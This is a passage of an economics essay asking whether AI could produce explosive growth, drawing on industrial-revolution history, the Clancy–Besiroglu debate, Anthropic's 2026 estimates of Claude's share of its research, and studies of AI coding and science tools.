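In the United States, mechanization probably mattered more by freeing workers for other jobs. In 1870, half of American workers were in farming, compared with 22% in Britain. American industry was already over 50% more productive per worker than British industry, and this lead was only slightly larger in 2007. Broadberry concludes that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving people out of farming and by improving its services. Farm machines helped make the move out of farming possible.

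### Substitution away from land

If the Industrial Revolution sped up growth mainly by freeing the economy from its dependence on land, it is weaker evidence of how automating human work affects growth. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an analysis on an online forum, argues for this explanation. Before the Industrial Revolution, people relied on land for food, animal feed and firewood. Coal and steam then supplied energy without using much land. The analysis concludes that this substitution would have been enough to cause the observed growth, even without other productivity gains.

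The argument relies on estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues. If equipment keeps pace with the number of workers and the amount of land is fixed, their model implies

wage growth ≈ productivity growth − α × population growth

where α measures the importance of land in production. They estimate that α fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860. With population growing by 1.34% a year, the higher value would reduce wages by about 0.7% a year unless productivity rose to compensate. At the lower value, the loss would be about 0.4%.

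Bouscasse and colleagues need productivity growth of 16% per decade between 1800 and 1870 to explain the data if they hold the importance of land constant, but only 5% if they let it fall. Substitution away from land thus accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent productivity growth. The remaining 5% is still two and a half times the rate of 1600–1800. They say that structural change explains "much of" the increase in growth, which is a weaker claim than the forum analysis makes.

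The level of α is also uncertain. Crafts reports that land rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860, which supports a large decline in land's importance, but from a starting point much lower than 0.54. Bouscasse and colleagues explain that land's share of income can be below α if land and labour are hard to substitute for each other. But if α was about 0.22, population growth would have reduced wages by only 0.3% a year, and the escape from land would explain less.

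The dates fit less well than the analysis suggests. In the analysis, steam enabled rapid substitution from around 1800, but steam was adding almost nothing to national productivity then. Coal used for heat is a better candidate, since Londoners were burning it instead of firewood long before steam engines became common. The model can't show when the change began, because it holds land's importance constant until the 1760s, when the data on capital start.

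Total British output grew by 2.1% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, and output per person by 0.74%, which is too slow to call explosive. The stronger part of the argument is that growth can speed up when a technology replaces an input that is hard to increase. In nineteenth-century Britain that input was land, and replacing it did not require machines to take over most human tasks.

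### Gains that official figures miss

Official figures could understate past growth because they often miss the benefits of new products. Suppose an electric bulb costs as much per hour as a candle but gives a hundred times as much light. If statisticians treat the two as equivalent, they record no change in price, although the price of light has fallen by 99%.

In his 1990s paper *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus compared the cost of a given amount of light from sources such as candles, oil lamps and electric bulbs. He found that a conventional price index would have overstated the change in the price of light by about 3.6% a year since 1800, or roughly a thousandfold in total.

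Even an error of that size across the whole economy would not make past growth explosive. Correcting it would raise estimated annual growth from 2% to about 5.6%, still far below 20%. It would also imply that output per person rose more than 200-fold in a century, instead of about sevenfold. That is hard to believe, because food and housing made up much of people's spending a century ago and have not improved nearly as much as lighting.

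If growth had been 20% a year for a decade, output would have risen about sixfold while official figures showed a rise of only 22%. For both to be true, price indexes would have had to overstate prices by a factor of five by the end of the decade. At the rate of error Nordhaus found for light, they would overstate prices by about 42% over a decade. Revisions to national accounts are much smaller than that. Broadberry reports that a change of price index raised estimated British growth between 1950 and 1990 by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

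Correcting for new products could still change how growth appears to have varied over time. If statisticians missed more of the gains from new products after 1800 than before, because new products appeared more often, growth accelerated more than measured. If the missed gains also grew during the twentieth century, growth rose over that century instead of staying flat. But correcting a constant error would raise every year's growth by the same amount, so twentieth-century growth would look just as steady.

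Any correction to past growth figures would also have to apply to forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth using output as statistical agencies measure it under good conditions, which include counting new kinds of products. If AI brings benefits that those agencies miss, measured growth could stay below the threshold even while living standards improve much faster.

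## Whether AI would repeat the historical pattern

Jones and Tonetti estimate that after 1950, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks in American private business each year. Growth stayed near 2%. If AI only kept up that pace, there would be little reason to expect explosive growth. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no other improvement in technology, growth of 20% a year would require machines to take over about 14% of the remaining tasks each year (0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20), roughly eight times the estimated rate. At that rate, machines would take over more than three-quarters of the tasks people do now within ten years. The other way to get explosive growth is to automate every task.

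### The 2023 debate

Clancy and Besiroglu held their debate in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Besiroglu thought it about 80% likely that AI at least as general and capable as people would arrive this century. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Clancy assigned most of that probability to growth of around 20%, near the low end of the definition. Besiroglu ended the debate by saying that any estimate between 25% and 75% was a fair balance of the evidence, so the two were closer than their opening figures suggest.

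Besiroglu expects AI to break the historical pattern because of how ideas affect growth. Any number of people can use the same equation at once, whereas a building gets crowded. An economy that doubles its workers and equipment can double its output by copying what it already does. It also has twice the resources for finding new ideas, which everyone can then use, so output more than doubles. On this theory, growth stayed near 2% in the twentieth century because human populations can't grow by more than a few per cent a year. Electricity and computers didn't remove that limit because neither could fully replace people. AI that could fully replace people would remove it, since a company can add AI workers as fast as it can pay for chips.

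Clancy answers that earlier automation was already a test of this idea. People once unloaded ships by hand, stood at assembly lines, and did sums as "computers". Machines took over much of this work, and companies could in principle have built as many of them as they wanted. The displaced workers moved to work that machines couldn't do. Besiroglu expects this combination of more machine labour and more people on the remaining tasks to raise growth, but growth held steady. Books also took over some non-physical work, passing on knowledge that people once had to share face to face.

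Clancy agrees with Besiroglu that investors will concentrate on automating whatever limits output, but thinks they have always done so. Since the growing effort to automate didn't speed up growth, he suspects that Besiroglu's model leaves out something important. Jones and Tonetti's accounting also allows that the extra effort may have kept growth at 2%, if productivity would hardly have grown without new automation.

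In reply, Besiroglu contrasts the piecemeal, costly automation of the past with AI that could do everything a person can and would fit into existing ways of working. Earlier automation also depended on engineers to design each machine and reorganize the factory around it. With AI, more computing power can replace some of this engineering, because a larger model often performs well at many tasks without being designed for each one.

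The farm and factory records support the description of past automation. Farmers bought separate machines, decades apart, for reaping, threshing and picking corn, and shoe factories had to reorganize nearly every step of production. But the contrast with AI holds only if AI can do "everything a person can". If AI were excellent at some tasks and poor at others, firms would still have to rearrange work around a machine that does only part of it.

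The last difference Besiroglu cites is speed. He says the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade, growing about 100-million-fold. These figures don't quite match, since twenty doublings give about a million-fold increase, but either would be far faster than any growth in the number of engineers. Clancy remarks that economic growth hadn't accelerated in response. That is weak evidence, because AI still did very little paid work in 2023.

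From this trend, Besiroglu expects that enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks will follow within a few decades of having enough for 20%. If actual automation took thirty years to go from 20% to 90%, people's share of the tasks would shrink by about 7% a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, even unlimited machines would then add only about 10 percentage points to annual growth. Adding 20 points would require the same change in about 16 years. Besiroglu's case for explosive growth therefore depends on the shorter end of "a few decades", a higher elasticity or automation of the last 10% of tasks.

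### Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks"

Clancy's best guess is that many small obstacles will slow how quickly AI takes over tasks. Most work requires doing something in the physical world, so automating it requires good robots. Some jobs produce no written record for a machine to learn from, and an AI might have to learn them at the speed of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow, and diseases in medical trials take time to progress. People may prefer human teachers and live musicians. Professions such as law and plumbing require a licence. In advertising, patent disputes and much of politics, each side's AI might mainly cancel out the other's.

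Besiroglu concentrates on regulation, time and materials. On regulation, he notes that the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and a government would need extraordinary surveillance to prevent it. This argument applies better to bans on building AI than to licensing laws, since a regulator can still refuse to recognize a prescription or building plan that no licensed person has signed. On licensing, Besiroglu argues that the potential gains are large enough to give businesses and governments a strong reason to change the laws.

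He suggests that a company could save time by launching many rocket designs at once instead of one a year, planning its experiments better and replacing some of them with simulations. Running tests side by side helps less when the design of each test depends on the previous result. Besiroglu says an objection about materials should show that the resource is vital, very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that a huge effort could not increase the supply tenfold. He doubts that anyone has shown this for rare earth metals.

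He gives no direct answer about the preference for human company or contests in which rivals' efforts cancel out. Because of cost disease, human company and these contests could both take a larger share of spending as AI makes other things cheaper.

Clancy argues that these obstacles would slow different industries, not that any one of them would be enough to prevent explosive growth. He thinks explosive growth requires favourable answers to a long series of open questions. He also sees a circularity in the argument that AI's rewards would overcome regulation. AI would already have to be very powerful to offer such large rewards, but regulation could stop it from becoming that powerful in practice.

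Later that year, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil reviewed the arguments about AI and explosive growth, covering much of the same ground. They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

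### How much of the economy AI would have to automate

In a version of Clancy's argument that circulates online, machines may now do over 90% of the manufacturing jobs that people did fifty years ago, yet world growth came nowhere near doubling. The usual reply is that 90% automation makes each remaining worker about ten times as productive, and that manufacturing is only part of the economy.

The reply is right about the size of the effect. Suppose manufacturing starts with 20% of both output and workers. If people buy ten times as many goods, total output rises to 2.8 times its old level, or about 2% a year over fifty years. If they buy no more goods and the spare workers move to other industries, total output rises by only 18%, or about 0.3% a year. The actual increase would usually be between these two, and neither would stand out in the growth figures.

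Farming is a harder case for this reply because it employed three-quarters of American workers in 1800, so automating it could raise national output several times over. Growth stayed moderate mainly because the change took more than 150 years.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, thinks that AI could have extreme effects by completely automating a small part of the economy. The article examines what he saw as the weakest point in his series of essays arguing that AI might make this century the most important in history. He accepts almost entirely the objection that if AI could do only 99% of what scientific progress requires, the last 1% might hold back everything else. For example, AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get official approval.

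He answers that complete automation need not extend to the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop better and better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers in space. Each of these would help produce the others, so energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively while people went on teaching, nursing and cutting hair.

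Nineteenth-century Britain had a loop like this. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, coal smelted iron, and iron made more engines. But people had to dig the coal and build the engines, so the loop couldn't grow much faster than the workforce and its productivity allowed. A loop that needed no people would behave like the fully automated economy in the models.

Such a loop would still take time to show up in national output. Suppose it starts at 1% of the economy and grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Valued at constant prices, total growth would pass 20% after about 22 years. But if the relative price of its products fell as fast as its relative output rose, its share of spending would stay at 1% and measured growth would be only about 2.3%. The world could still change enormously in that time, with far more computers and robots. Karnofsky's argument therefore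 works better for transformative AI than for explosive GDP growth. He also says he hasn't thoroughly shown that such a loop could avoid bottlenecks.

### Claude's share of research at Anthropic

If Besiroglu is right, AI will take over part of the work of automation itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular public figures on how much of the work of building AI is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The scale used for the estimate comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. Reuters gives the starting share as 1% in March, while Anthropic gives it as under 1% in February.

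If the share rose from 1% to 26%, Claude took the lead in about a quarter of the work that it hadn't led before:

(0.99 − 0.74) / 0.99 ≈ 25%

At Jones and Tonetti's rate of 1.7% a year, machines would take over just under 1% of the remaining tasks in six months. Taken at face value, the change at Anthropic was about thirty times as fast. At that pace, machines would take over about 44% of the remaining work there in a year, well above the 14% that explosive growth would require across the economy.

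There are two reasons not to take it at face value. First, "led" does not mean "automated". Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured, so the automated share was still zero under the strict definition. Claude was more like a tractor with a driver. Second, the ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which might overestimate or underestimate how much a person contributed to a project.

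The 26% is also a share of the company's current work, not of a fixed list of tasks from February. KSL reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Some of this may have been work that nobody would have paid people to do. If people kept doing 100 units of work and agents added 35 new ones, AI would lead 26% of the total (35 / 135) without having taken over any human tasks.

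Comparing one company with a national average is also a problem, because the 1.7% averages over firms that automated quickly and firms that didn't automate at all. A mill that replaced its handlooms with power looms could automate most of its weaving in a few months, while British weaving as a whole took decades. Anthropic makes the technology, employs people who know how to use it, and does nearly all its work on computers, so fast change there was likely under either side's theory. The rate across the rest of the economy would be much better evidence.

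### How much faster the research goes

AI can take on a larger role in research without speeding it up in proportion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports on the risk assessment that Anthropic published in August. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and systems. Anthropic thought that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI.

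This fits the simple weak-link model. If machines take over 26% of tasks and the workers move to the rest, output rises by at least 35% and, at an elasticity of 0.3, by at most 54%. The comparison is loose because AI also helped people with work it didn't lead. Reuters reported that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, found a somewhat larger change using a different comparison. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), METR studied about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's own help accounted for much of the change. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's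 August statement. METR compared one year with the previous one, so its figure can include the effect of more computing power and more staff, while Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The qualifier "well-specified tasks" also matters, because a model can improve quickly at problems with clear instructions and still struggle with the vaguer parts of a job.

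Even a confirmed doubling would be only an early step in Besiroglu's chain. Faster research would still have to produce AI that can do more kinds of work, businesses would have to adopt it, and their output would have to rise. The best evidence on the last step comes from software.

### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents that work alone on an assigned task. To measure the tools' effects, they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widely used.

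After adopting all three, developers wrote about seventeen times as much code but published only 1.3 times as many finished versions of their software.

| Stage of production | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
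| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, decide what to include and prepare it for users. Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. At that elasticity, in an economy with two equally important tasks, unlimited output of one would raise total output by only 26% if the other stayed the same. That is close to the 30% rise in releases, though their model has more than two stages.

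Autonomous agents apparently added little or nothing to releases, although they increased the number of commits. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside the developer raised them by 20%, which together account for the whole 30% increase. This suggests that firms have to reorganize their work around AI, as Besiroglu says they did around earlier machines.

Releases may understate what developers produced. There were about thirteen times as many lines of code per release as before, and some of that code probably added useful features, but AI can also write ten lines where a programmer would have written one. To see whether people were getting more use from software, the researchers looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any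 of the four. The data can't show whether many of the additional apps were poor or customers need longer to find and adopt them.

The matching also leaves some doubt about cause and effect, since developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project. Tests with non-AI coding tools reduced this doubt somewhat. The marketplaces leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more. The study measures what happened fairly soon after adoption, so its elasticity is weak evidence of how far firms could move programmers into reviewing, or hand the reviewing to AI, over ten years.

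### Scientists and their untested ideas

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists and examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they mostly put that time back into research. In a forty-hour week, that would allow about a fifth more work. This is a substantial gain, but it is based on the scientists' own estimates and measures hours of work rather than discoveries.

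The same scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had made analysis and writing easier, so the delays moved to physical experiments and to checking AI output. Clancy's example of research that has to wait for diseases to progress is one such bottleneck. Besiroglu would expect laboratories to respond by automating experiments and running more of them in parallel. A backlog gives them a reason to do so, but the survey doesn't show whether they have.

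Use of AI in science is also still uneven. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, though, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists.

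### Observations that would favour each side

So far, AI's effect on finished software looks similar to that of earlier automation, but its spread through the work of one AI company looks faster. The two sides would expect different things next.

| What to measure | If AI repeats the old pattern | If AI breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, across the economy | About 2% | About 14% or more |
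| Software releases and use | Keep lagging far behind the amount of code | Start to catch up as AI reviews and tests code |
| Moving AI to a new kind of work | Takes years of reorganization each time | Takes months, often with the same model |
| Tasks that hold back output | Stay with people for decades | Pass to machines soon after they become valuable |
| Time for income per person to triple | About 55 years | About 6 years at 20% growth |

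The last row comes from the end of the debate, when Clancy proposed that the two debaters meet again once GDP per person had tripled. The other measures should change well before income does, so there is no need to wait that long. The measure in the first row would be the most informative, but no statistical agency publishes it. A yearly survey of a fixed list of tasks, in ordinary firms as well as AI companies, would provide it.

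Some striking events would fit both Clancy's view and Besiroglu's. Clancy expects certain industries to see explosive progress, become cheap and shrink as a share of GDP, so a thousandfold fall in the cost of writing code or designing molecules would not decide between them. Neither would a few more years of 2% growth, because Besiroglu's prediction is about AI that can do most or all human tasks. The delays in software and science show that today's AI does not yet do all of even those jobs.

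The signs of Karnofsky's loop would be different. Factories would make chips, solar panels and robots with almost no staff, and their output would keep growing by 30% a year or more without additional workers. Falling prices could keep this growth from showing up in GDP for a long time, so physical quantities would be more useful to track, such as the number of robots and the amount of electricity and computing power produced or used.
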